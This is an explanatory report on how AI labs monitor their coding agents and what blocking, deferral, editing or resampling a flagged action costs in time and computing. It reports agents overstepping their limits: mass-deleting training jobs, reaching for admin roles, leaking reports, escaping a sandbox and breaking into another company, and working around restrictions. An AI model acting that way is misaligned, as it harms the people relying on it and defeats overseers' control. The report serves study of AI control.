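# What it costs AI labs to block, rewrite, hand over or retry the actions of their coding agents

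## What can a lab do when its coding agent proposes a suspicious action?

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code and runs commands in a series of steps, with little human input. A programmer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI lab Anthropic to the coding agent it sells, says the agent can run any command that a user could type into a terminal. That includes commands that delete files, change databases or send data over the internet.

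Labs commonly use their own models, including these agents, for their own work, sometimes before public release. This is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

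An agent inside a lab can often reach the lab's source code, computing clusters and ongoing training runs. Apollo Research warns that internal systems may have wider permissions and weaker safeguards than public ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units into which a cluster divides its work). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran.

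A lab can always withdraw the agent. OpenAI did this in 2026 with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. It paused internal access after the model took unwanted actions, and restored access once new safeguards were in place (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). But a pause also stops the agent's useful work. To keep the agent running, a lab must deal with individual actions, and its options depend on how the agent runs.

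### How an agent works

A coding agent's model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model sends a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

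In a short example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent asks to run the test suite and gets back three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file and runs the tests again. They now pass, so it writes a closing message. Each of the agent's requests is an action, meaning one step that it proposes to carry out.

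An agent's action is only a proposal until the harness runs it, and the lab controls the harness. Anthropic's software lets developers add their own code to intercept a request before it runs, and change or reject it. If the request is rejected, the agent receives a rejection message instead of the command's output. It then usually tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

### An agent that cleans up too much

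Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several examples from the company's internal log of incidents in which its agents went wrong. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, usually managed with a program called Git. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues can fetch them and add to them. Git's *Remote Branches* explains that the two sets do not synchronise automatically, so pushing a branch to the server or deleting it there takes an explicit command.

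The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued the command to delete them.

Anthropic would stop this action because the request was vague, the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion is destructive and irreversible. "Irreversible" is a little strong, because deleting a branch on the server removes a pointer to the work. According to Git, the server generally keeps the work itself until its next clear-out of unused data, so an accidental deletion is often easy to repair. On GitHub, a widely used hosting service, users can also restore the branch behind a closed pull request (a proposal to merge a branch into the main code), according to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*. Still, somebody has to notice the deletion in time, and until then colleagues may be looking for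 the missing branches.

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, understanding the user's goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that somebody planted in a file or web page. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The branch deletion looks like overeagerness, and nothing in the example suggests bad intent. But the command would be the same in all four cases, so stopping it would save the branches whatever the reason.

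### Checking before or after

A monitor is a model or program that judges whether an agent's action, or the record of its work, looks harmful or unauthorised. A monitor that checks an action before it runs can stop it, but the action has to wait for the check to finish. A monitor that reviews an action afterwards can raise an alarm, but it can't prevent damage such as deleted branches.

*Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, links the choice to the monitor's purpose. A lab can wait for the answer if it wants to learn how its agents misbehave so that it can correct them later, but it often can't wait if it wants to prevent the damage. How long it can wait depends on the action. A security hole in new code harms nobody until somebody exploits it, so a review that finds the hole before then is as good as a check beforehand. Confidential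 code that an agent has posted on the internet can't be made secret again, however quickly the alarm comes. The deleted branches fall in between, since the lab can still restore them if the review arrives before the server's next clear-out.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly under either heading. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer reads every pull request after the agent has written the code but before the code joins the main version. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the whole record of a session as it grows, and can pause the session and alert the user. Pausing can prevent further steps but can't undo those that have already run. If the user finds that the alarm was false, they let the model continue.

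Checking actions before they run is generally less efficient than reviewing them later. Redwood Research gives two reasons: the agent has to wait for each check, and the monitor has to examine actions one at a time, while a later review could cover a long stretch of work at once. Labs therefore have a reason to check selectively. Anthropic's agent, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit. It saves no such copy before changing databases and other remote systems, so checks are more useful for those changes.

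Monitors also make mistakes. They can stop a harmless action, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. The example above would be a false alarm if the user did mean the branches on the server and the agent had picked out only dead ones. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions stopped, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions let through. Making a given monitor stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

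Nearly everything a coding agent does in ordinary work is harmless, so even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can stop more harmless actions than harmful ones. Most of the lab's responses would then be unnecessary, so false alarms can be a large part of a safeguard's burden. OpenAI accepted a code reviewer that finds somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it expects users to bypass a safeguard that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

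### What can happen to the deletion

Suppose a monitor flags the command to delete the branches before it runs. The lab can block the command, edit it, hand the step over to a trusted model or a person, or resample, which means having the agent try again. Editing, resampling and deferring to a trusted model come from research on AI control, which is meant for models whose intentions nobody can verify. Blocking and asking a person are older and more familiar.

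**Blocking** means refusing to run the proposed action, so the branches stay on the server. A crude system might end the task there. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, both already in use, the agent is told why the action was refused and continues working. It might then delete only the old branches on the user's machine, or list those on the server and ask which to delete. Both systems halt the agent after repeated refusals (Anthropic; Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

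**Deferral** means handing the suspicious step to a person or to a more trusted model. If it goes to a person, the harness holds the command until the user approves or refuses it. Few alternatives would work better for this command, because the doubt is about what the user meant, and the user knows that.

A trusted model is one that the lab is confident will not deliberately cause harm, and it is usually weaker than the agent's own model. It receives the request and the task history and proposes its own step, which the harness runs instead of the deletion. For example, it might list the branches with the date each was last changed. The agent's own model then takes over again. "Trusted" refers only to the model's intentions, and a weaker model could misread "old branches" just as the stronger one did.

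**Editing** also uses a trusted model, but here the model rewrites the suspicious command, and the harness runs the result. The rewrite might limit the deletion to branches on the user's own machine, or to branches whose work is already part of the main code. Editing can preserve good parts of the stronger model's proposal, such as a sensible way of picking out the old branches. But the weaker model has to understand a command that it might not have been able to write, and identify the problem in it.

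**Resampling** means having the same model generate the step again. The harness discards the deletion and sends the model the same prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the second proposal may differ from the first, and the agent may begin by listing the branches and asking. Unlike a blocked agent, it gets no refusal or reason, because the discarded command never enters its history. The new proposal then goes to the monitor. Resampling works best when the first proposal was a fluke. If the wording of the request led the model to target the server, it may well do so again, and Redwood Research worries that a model that meant to do harm would also repeat its attempt.

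### Four kinds of cost

Each of these responses takes something from the lab's own work, which may be time, computing, quality or people's attention. While the agent waits, it can't get on with its task, and perhaps neither can the engineer who needs its results. The computing is used for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Labs count and price inference in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Quality suffers when the agent does a task worse than it would have done, or leaves it unfinished. Engineers also spend time and concentration on the agent's requests when they could be doing something else.

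Checking an action adds waiting time and uses computing power, even when the monitor finds nothing. Responding adds further overhead, but only for the actions the monitor flags.

| Response | Waiting time | Computing | Quality of work | People's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | While the agent finds another way | The extra steps | Suffers if the task needed the blocked action | None, unless the agent gets stuck |
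| Deferral to a person | Until the person answers | Very little | Little effect if the person judges well | The main cost |
| Deferral to a trusted model | While the trusted model writes a step | The trusted model's reading and writing | Suffers if the weaker model's step is worse | None |
| Editing | While the trusted model rewrites the step | The trusted model's reading and writing | Suffers if the rewrite breaks or blunts the step | None |
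| Resampling | One more attempt and one more check | The same | Little effect, since the same model does the work | None |

A trusted model needs more computation than the length of one command would suggest. In a long session, the prompt contains everything that has happened so far. To avoid reprocessing it all at each step, providers store the results of earlier processing and reuse them as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Bolin lists changing models mid-conversation among the things that prevent this reuse. A trusted model that steps in late in a task may therefore have to process the whole history from the start, whether it writes its own step or edits the agent's. Resampling avoids this because the same model receives the same prompt.

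When an agent defers to a person, it may wait much longer than the person takes to review the action. An engineer watching the session may need only a moment to see that the command would delete branches on the server, but if the engineer has gone home, the agent may wait all night for that review. Redwood Research expects human review to become prohibitively expensive as agents take on more work, unless only a tiny fraction of actions need it. The time that deferral takes, for both the agent and the engineer, therefore depends a good deal on the monitor's false alarm rate.

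## Which responses do AI labs use, and which have they only proposed?

OpenAI and Anthropic both block suspicious actions by their own coding agents and turn to a person when blocking leaves the agent stuck. Google DeepMind has published a plan that includes blocking, but the monitor it has described for its internal coding agents reviews their work after the fact. In the accounts discussed below, none of the three labs describes editing actions or deferring to a trusted model. Only OpenAI describes resampling, as a way to study its agents' behaviour.

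### Blocking at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Its coding agent, Codex, already ran in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. To act outside the sandbox, Codex needed the user's approval, unless the user had switched to a mode without these limits. With Auto-review, a second agent makes that decision instead. Trębacz and colleagues want this second agent to refuse actions that could do serious or lasting harm, such as exposing passwords, deleting data or weakening security settings. It can still approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested.

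OpenAI tested Auto-review before using it internally. Its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a useful test, so it added artificial ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the artificial actions in which an agent was overeager. It also refused 99.3% of those in which planted instructions had led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attacks that delete or tamper with data, but Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional actions it missed were too minor to need blocking. Results on artificial cases are a weak guide to how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions in real work, but they gave OpenAI enough confidence to start using it.

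Auto-review began as an optional feature, but by the end of April it accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. In May, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) included it in a description of the company's own set-up. By October, OpenAI required it for all internal use of Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

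Besides Auto-review, OpenAI uses fixed rules to stop actions, and these need no judgement from a model. Its network policy lets Codex contact expected sites, blocks certain others, and requires approval for the rest. One published example blocks Pastebin, a website where anybody can post text. Other rules allow harmless commands without approval, including some that only look up information about a computing cluster. Administrators can also enforce settings that employees can't override, and in the published example these settings keep Codex inside the sandbox.

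Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode, which it described in August 2026 as the default for all internal use of Claude Code. Customers can switch it off, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its own staff can, so auto mode may not be mandatory for them.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including the mass deletion of training jobs described earlier. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and left the user to choose the next step. In the third, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples for a product announcement, so they show that auto mode blocks actions inside the company but not how often those blocks are correct.

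After most refusals, the agent can try another approach. Anthropic makes an exception for actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Both companies also offer customers the systems they use themselves. Auto-review is available to Codex customers, and OpenAI has published auto-review's code. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to turn it on. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

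### Review after the fact at OpenAI

Auto-review examines only requests to act outside the sandbox, so most of what Codex does runs without a check beforehand. OpenAI has a separate monitor that reads its agents' sessions afterwards. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the version that the company described in March 2026 used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its commands. It finished reading within 30 minutes of the end of a session, rated the severity of anything suspicious and alerted staff.

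By then, OpenAI had been running the monitor for five months, on tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one session in ten thousand, led to alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. That was few enough for OpenAI's safety and security teams to review. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but OpenAI couldn't confidently measure how much it missed in ordinary work.

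The review can also help prevent later incidents. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

In March, OpenAI also hoped that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they ran. The monitor still didn't do this in October, judging by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which covers OpenAI's post of 29 October. For internal Codex use, an AI reviewer now read the record at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarised its earlier work to free up space in its prompt. OpenAI was moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. A turn lasts from the user's message to the agent's final reply and can contain hundreds of actions, so nearly all of them would have run before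 the review.

Such a review can still come in time to prevent the worst of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a research sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had every reason to prepare the system for an incident it already knew about. But the result suggests that a half-hour delay matters much less when the harm takes many steps than when a single command can delete a database.

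OpenAI also widened the monitoring. In August, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and hadn't covered every use of a model with tools. By 18 November, the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

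The November post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and cuts training off from the live internet. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may need access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, says that OpenAI then depends more on the model's training, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. The term "real-time" doesn't specify whether a check has to finish before the action runs. Auto-review does finish first for actions at the edge of the sandbox, but the October monitor reads the record too late to check an action before it runs.

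For research jobs, OpenAI has Control Room, a system announced on 9 November that can cut a job off from its model. Before producing more output, the software that runs the model uses the job's identification number to check whether the job may continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction to end the job. Control Room covers work such as training, evaluation and data processing, but Raj doesn't mention employees' coding sessions. Because Control Room stops the whole job, the agent gets no chance to find a safer way of finishing it.

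### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap on 18 June 2026. It covers AI that Google deploys internally, and it treats agents as possible insider threats. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it as the lab's plan to monitor and contain more capable agents.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's plan to base safeguards on what a model can do. One scale, from D1 to D4, rates a model's ability to avoid detection and determines how Google should monitor it. Google now reads the model's written reasoning. If that stops being reliable, Google would have to study the agent's behaviour more closely and perhaps inspect the model's internal workings.

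The other scale, from R1 to R3, rises with the model's ability to carry out an attack and determines how Google should respond. For low-risk actions that it can reverse, Google can read the record later and quickly repair any damage. It would have to block especially dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, before they ran. Google would probably review the deletion of branches on a shared server afterwards, because somebody can often restore them. Anthropic would stop the same command before it ran, so the two labs seem to differ on which actions need a check first.

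Google has tried the slower kind of review with a prototype that analysed a million coding-agent tasks, sorted suspicious events into the roadmap's categories and passed findings to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misinterpreted the task or went too far in trying to complete it, as in the branch example.

The lab used what it learned to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. Shah and Flynn say this lets Google respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. They don't say whether the monitor can stop a deletion or only react quickly afterwards. They also don't describe Gemini Spark as one of Google's internal coding agents, so its monitor is poor evidence of how Google treats those agents.

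The post describes some planned safeguards in the present tense, which makes it hard to tell what already runs. For example, it says a supervising model "can step in to block the action", but this is in an outline of what Google plans to deploy. The post clearly describes only two monitoring systems as built, the prototype and the Gemini Spark monitor. Google judges its monitoring by the share of traffic it covers, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. None of these measures would show how often false alarms delayed someone's work.

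### Where people still decide

Before Auto-review and auto mode, coding agents normally asked the user about any action that needed permission. Both systems removed most of those requests but kept the user as a fallback. If Auto-review refuses an action and Codex can't find an acceptable alternative, Codex stops and asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

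OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause its long-running model and alert the user. The monitor follows whole sessions because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user wouldn't approve. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often. In July 2026, only a limited group had access to the model.

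In all these cases, the agent waits for an answer from the person who gave it its task. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August for its new monitoring, the most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agent can apparently keep working while they investigate, so this is an emergency stop after the fact rather than deferral. Sending findings to people, as Google's prototype does, isn't deferral either, because no action is waiting for their decision.

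### Editing, trusted models and resampling

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a second model to judge an agent's actions, but in both companies' accounts that model only approves or refuses them. Letting it write a replacement would be a fairly small technical step. Anthropic's software already lets developers change an agent's request before it runs.

Anthropic does let software alter one part of the exchange, the material that the agent's model reads. A scanner checks incoming web pages, files and command outputs for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, the system adds a warning before the model reads the material. Unlike editing an action, this doesn't change what the harness runs.

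Google DeepMind comes closest to suggesting that a trusted model might take over. Shah and Flynn compare their approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who can brake, which corresponds to blocking, or take the wheel, which sounds like deferral to a trusted model. But outside this comparison, the only response they mention is blocking. They almost certainly knew about the alternatives, because their acknowledgements include Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who helped develop them.

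Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to use resampling, generating several continuations from the same point in an agent's work, to find out why the agent behaved as it did. OpenAI would run this experiment on finished sessions, so none of the new continuations would replace an action in live work.

The table lists the responses each lab has described for its own coding agents. "Not described" means only that the response doesn't appear in the accounts discussed here.

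| Lab | Blocking | Deferral to a person | Deferral to a trusted model | Editing | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In use: Auto-review since April 2026, compulsory for internal Codex use by October | In use: when Codex is stuck after a refusal (April 2026), or a monitor pauses a long session (July 2026) | Not described | Not described | Planned, for research only (October 2026) |
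| Anthropic | In use: auto mode, the internal default by August 2026 | In use: after repeated blocks (August 2026) | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Google DeepMind | Planned for high-risk actions (June 2026) | Not described; people review findings afterwards | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Two of these three labs have settled on blocking an action, giving the agent a reason and letting it try again. At Google DeepMind, this is still a plan, which doesn't mention giving the agent a reason. Other model developers, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, may treat their agents differently.

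A lab may also use a response without announcing it. OpenAI's monitor had been running for five months when the company described it in March, and a lab could test editing its agents' actions for just as long without mentioning it. Labs also have some reason not to discuss their safeguards, since a detailed description might help someone evade them.

Even so, it's unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic routinely edits its agents' actions or hands them to a trusted model. Both companies have described what follows a refusal in some detail, and they would probably have mentioned a second model that wrote the next step. Trębacz and colleagues also list AI control techniques among the active research areas that could improve how OpenAI evaluates Auto-review, and they don't present Auto-review as protection against a model that hides harmful intentions. Google DeepMind's post gives too little detail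 about how the lab responds to its internal coding agents today to rule out much.

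## How much waiting does a check before each action add?

A model usually takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to check an action, and the agent can't continue until the check finishes. Over a long task, the waiting can total minutes or hours, depending mainly on how many actions the lab checks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for its own agents, so the best measurements come from research prototypes.

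### Where the delay comes from

A coding agent works one step at a time, so a check before each command makes every step longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured this delay over 277 steps. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step by itself, and the monitor took another 1.57 seconds to review each step. At that rate, a request that led to 300 steps (an assumed number) would take almost eight minutes longer.

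Checks can be much faster than this. *AgentWall* (2026) compares each action with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys, and takes 0.2 milliseconds on average. The delay comes from using a model, and it grows with the amount of text the model writes. Llama Guard 3, another monitor in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, answered only "safe" or "unsafe" and took 0.15 seconds. Safety Sentry took ten times as long, but it also gave a reason and, where necessary, a question for the user. Monitors that are themselves agents can be slower still. In *ToolSafe* (2026), one such monitor took about eight times as long per check as a single model trained for the job.

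The same delay also slows short actions proportionally much more than long ones. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent sessions at the University of Washington, the median file read takes 27 milliseconds and the median edit takes 75. A one-second check would make that read almost forty times as long. Shell commands average four to six seconds, according to *VIGIL* (2026), so the same check would add only about a fifth to their running time. Since reading a file is also less likely to cause damage than running a command, it makes sense to exempt reads first.

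### How auto mode selects actions

Auto mode first applies fixed rules. Tools that can only read or search run immediately, and so do specific commands the user has allowed, such as one that runs a project's tests. Auto mode ignores broader permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, except for certain protected files. Version control keeps the earlier versions, so a programmer can review the changes later. Anthropic exempts these edits so that routine coding doesn't have to wait for the monitor.

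Everything else goes to the monitor, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the design that Anthropic has described, the monitor's model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning at length, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Only the last instruction in the prompt changes between the two stages, so the second can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

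Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code requests checks from the monitor. Originally, Claude Code sent each check as a separate request, which adds a "round-trip before execution", according to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Newer versions can have the server run the check as part of the request that produces the action. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website, this became the default on 19 September 2026. It probably saves some time, but Anthropic doesn't say how much.

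One check can also cover several operations. In a feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a short program that uses several tools, and the monitor checks the program once instead of each tool use. But auto mode adds checks when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The monitor reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, then reviews the second agent's work before the first agent reads the report.

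### How Auto-review selects actions

Auto-review checks an action only if it would leave the sandbox, whatever its type. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit those in permitted directories and run local commands without a review. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the system, lists the requests that need a review, including shell commands that need wider permissions, edits outside the permitted directories, network requests that the sandbox blocks, and visits to new websites.

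Each review probably takes longer than auto mode's one-word answer. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent that reads a shortened record of the session and gives a reason for its decision. It can look up missing information before deciding, but rarely does. When Trębacz and colleagues described the system in April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

OpenAI makes up for slower reviews by reviewing few actions. In its illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 need a review. The share varies with the work and how well the sandbox suits it. For example, if an agent often writes to a neighbouring directory outside the sandbox, every edit there needs a review. OpenAI advises users to add that directory to the sandbox or to allow a precise command, such as the one that runs their tests. It warns against allowing every command that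 begins with "python", because that could remove the boundary Auto-review is meant to guard. A lab can reduce the waiting by widening the sandbox, but then more actions run without a check.

### Adding up the waits

A simple formula gives the average wait that these designs add to each action:

**average added wait = share of actions checked × (fast check time + share flagged × slow check time)**

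The "share flagged" is the share of checked actions that the fast check passes on to the slow one. Auto-review has only one stage, so its average is the share of actions checked multiplied by the time per review.

OpenAI hasn't published how long each review takes. If we assume five seconds, the 720 reviews would take one hour, and checking all 10,000 actions would take almost 14 hours. An agent would need a little over ten hours to produce 10,000 steps at the 3.75 seconds per step measured in *SAFETY SENTRY*. The selective checks would add about a tenth to that time, while checking everything would more than double it. No engineer would have to wait for the whole hour, since 10,000 actions would normally be spread over many sessions.

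For auto mode, the times of both stages have to be assumed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) cites benchmarks in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin its answer. This estimate uses one second for the fast stage's one-word answer, which may be too low because auto mode normally uses a larger model, and another five seconds for the slow stage. In Anthropic's test, the fast stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and harmful ones are rare enough to ignore here. A checked action would then wait an average of 1 + 0.085 × 5 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds, compared with five seconds if the model reasoned about every action.

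Anthropic hasn't said what share of actions reaches the monitor. If we assume 30%, auto mode would add about 0.4 seconds per action, or 71 minutes over 10,000 actions. That is close to the hour for Auto-review only because of the numbers chosen, so it doesn't show that the two are equally fast. In this example, a lab would save more time by speeding up the fast check than the slow one. Halving the fast check would save half a second per checked action, while halving the slow one would save only about 0.2 seconds, because so few actions reach it.

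### What AgentBouncer measured

Joos and Pradel (2026) tested *AgentBouncer*, a system that checks what a command does while it runs. A command that runs a test suite may open thousands of files, and its text doesn't show everything the tests will do. AgentBouncer therefore intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It can refuse a request before the operating system carries it out.

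A typical task in the test required 28,167 of these decisions. If a model made all of them at the measured 3.3 seconds each, the checks for one task would take more than a day. AgentBouncer avoids this by settling about 97% of the decisions with a list of 60 standing permissions, which cover system programs, shared libraries and the like. It also reuses the model's earlier verdicts on the same task. When the model allows a request, it can extend the permission to a whole folder, such as one that holds temporary files from a test run. That left only 7.8 decisions per task for the model, which judges whether each request is necessary for the task and safe. These took about 25 seconds in total.

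Joos and Pradel measured AgentBouncer's overhead on 85 attack-free tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds, an increase of 79%, and the cost of using the models rose by 38%. The agent solved about as many tasks as it did without AgentBouncer. Model judgments took 25 seconds, only about half the extra time. Intercepting so many system calls may account for some of the rest.

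AgentSentinel, an earlier system that Joos and Pradel ran on the same tasks, added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost. At that rate, a one-minute task would take about four and a half minutes. AgentSentinel made 63.7 model calls per task, which averages a little over three seconds of added time per call. One AgentBouncer judgment takes about as long, so AgentSentinel seems to have been slower mainly because it called a model much more often. It also judges events only after they have happened, so it may not stop an action in time.

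### Would lab products be as slow?

The prototypes are a poor guide to the delay in auto mode or Auto-review, and they are hard to compare with one another. *StepGuard* (2026) checked every tool call, and its checks took up 7% of the total task time, but its test used short, non-coding tasks that needed about four tool calls each. AgentBouncer had to decide on thousands of system calls and added 79%, although it used a model for only 0.03% of its decisions.

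| System | What a model checks | Time per check | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | Every tool call | 0.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds per task, 7% of total task time |
| Safety Sentry | Every step | 1.6 seconds | 42% of the agent's own time per step |
| AgentBouncer | System calls that rules and earlier verdicts don't settle | 3.3 seconds | About 47 seconds per task, 79% more than without it |
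| AgentSentinel | Selected system events | About 3.4 seconds, estimated from the extra time | 356% more than without it |

The percentage slowdown also depends on how long the task would have taken without checks. AgentBouncer's 47 seconds were a large addition to a one-minute task, but they would add little to an hour of compiling and testing, provided the longer task didn't need many more checks. Small percentage differences may be meaningless. With two of the other defences Joos and Pradel tested, the agent finished slightly faster than with no defence, in one case by 6%, probably by chance.

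Joos and Pradel also used a different agent, mini-swe-agent, which does all its work through shell commands. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, so auto mode can recognise many harmless steps and let them through. The prototype used GPT-5.6 Luna for both the agent and the checks. Joos and Pradel suggest that a faster, specialised model could reduce the delay, and a lab is well placed to train one.

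The labs could show how much waiting these checks add by publishing their own measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature in March 2026, mentioned only a possible "small impact" on the time that tool calls take. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI tracks the delay from Auto-review and that the system gives up some speed for security, but they don't give a number.

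The nearest outside evidence comes from 338,000 Codex tool calls in SyFI TraceLab. On average, the time from the model's request to the recorded result was 1.38 seconds longer than the command took to run. The difference was at most 0.31 seconds in nine out of ten calls, but about 10 seconds or more in the slowest 1%. This pattern is consistent with most calls skipping the review and a few having to wait for it. But the difference also includes starting the shell and waiting for people to approve actions, so it is only an upper limit on the delay from automatic checks.

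### Ways to hide the wait

A harness could start running a command while the monitor was still checking it, and keep the result only if the monitor approved. The agent would then wait only for the slower of the two, not for both in turn. Assuming the command took five seconds and the check took two, the check would add no waiting.

Engineers already use a similar method to deal with slow tools. The system in *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts which tools the agent will need and starts them early. It reveals a result only after validating that step and all the earlier ones. This made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, cutting the time by about a quarter. The saving came from compilers, test suites and other slow commands, so it doesn't show how much time the method would save on safety checks.

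Running an action before the check finishes is safe only if the harness can undo it. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and running programs, and it runs ahead only on actions it can isolate this way. A lab could use such a sandbox to discard a bad edit, but the actions that most need a check, such as sending code to an outside website or deleting branches on a shared server, would still have to wait for the verdict.

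Another approach is to do the slow work once, at the start. *VIGIL* describes a system that uses a model to translate an agent's written instructions into formal rules. Ordinary software then checks each action against the rules, without using the model again. The system adds 4.38 seconds per run on average, nearly all of it at the beginning, and the delay doesn't grow with the number of steps. But it can enforce only what the instructions state explicitly. A request to "clean up old branches" probably wouldn't produce a rule about which branches the user meant.

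*AgentGuard* (2026) gives the agent rules drawn from earlier failures instead of running a separate check. Across 100 coding tasks, the average time rose by 3.7 seconds, from 93.3 to 97.0, and the share of runs that went wrong fell by 61%. However, the agent can still ignore the rules, and nothing stops it if it does.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks only once, just before the agent's final reply, because checking every call would noticeably slow the agent. The commands have already run by then, so the check reviews them after the fact, as OpenAI does when it reads finished sessions.

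A lab can also make up for the delay by speeding up the rest of the agent's work. OpenAI's *speeding up agentic workflows with websockets* describes keeping a connection open between the harness and the model, so that the harness sends only what is new at each step instead of the whole conversation. The checks take as long as before, but the whole task may finish sooner.

### When the wait matters

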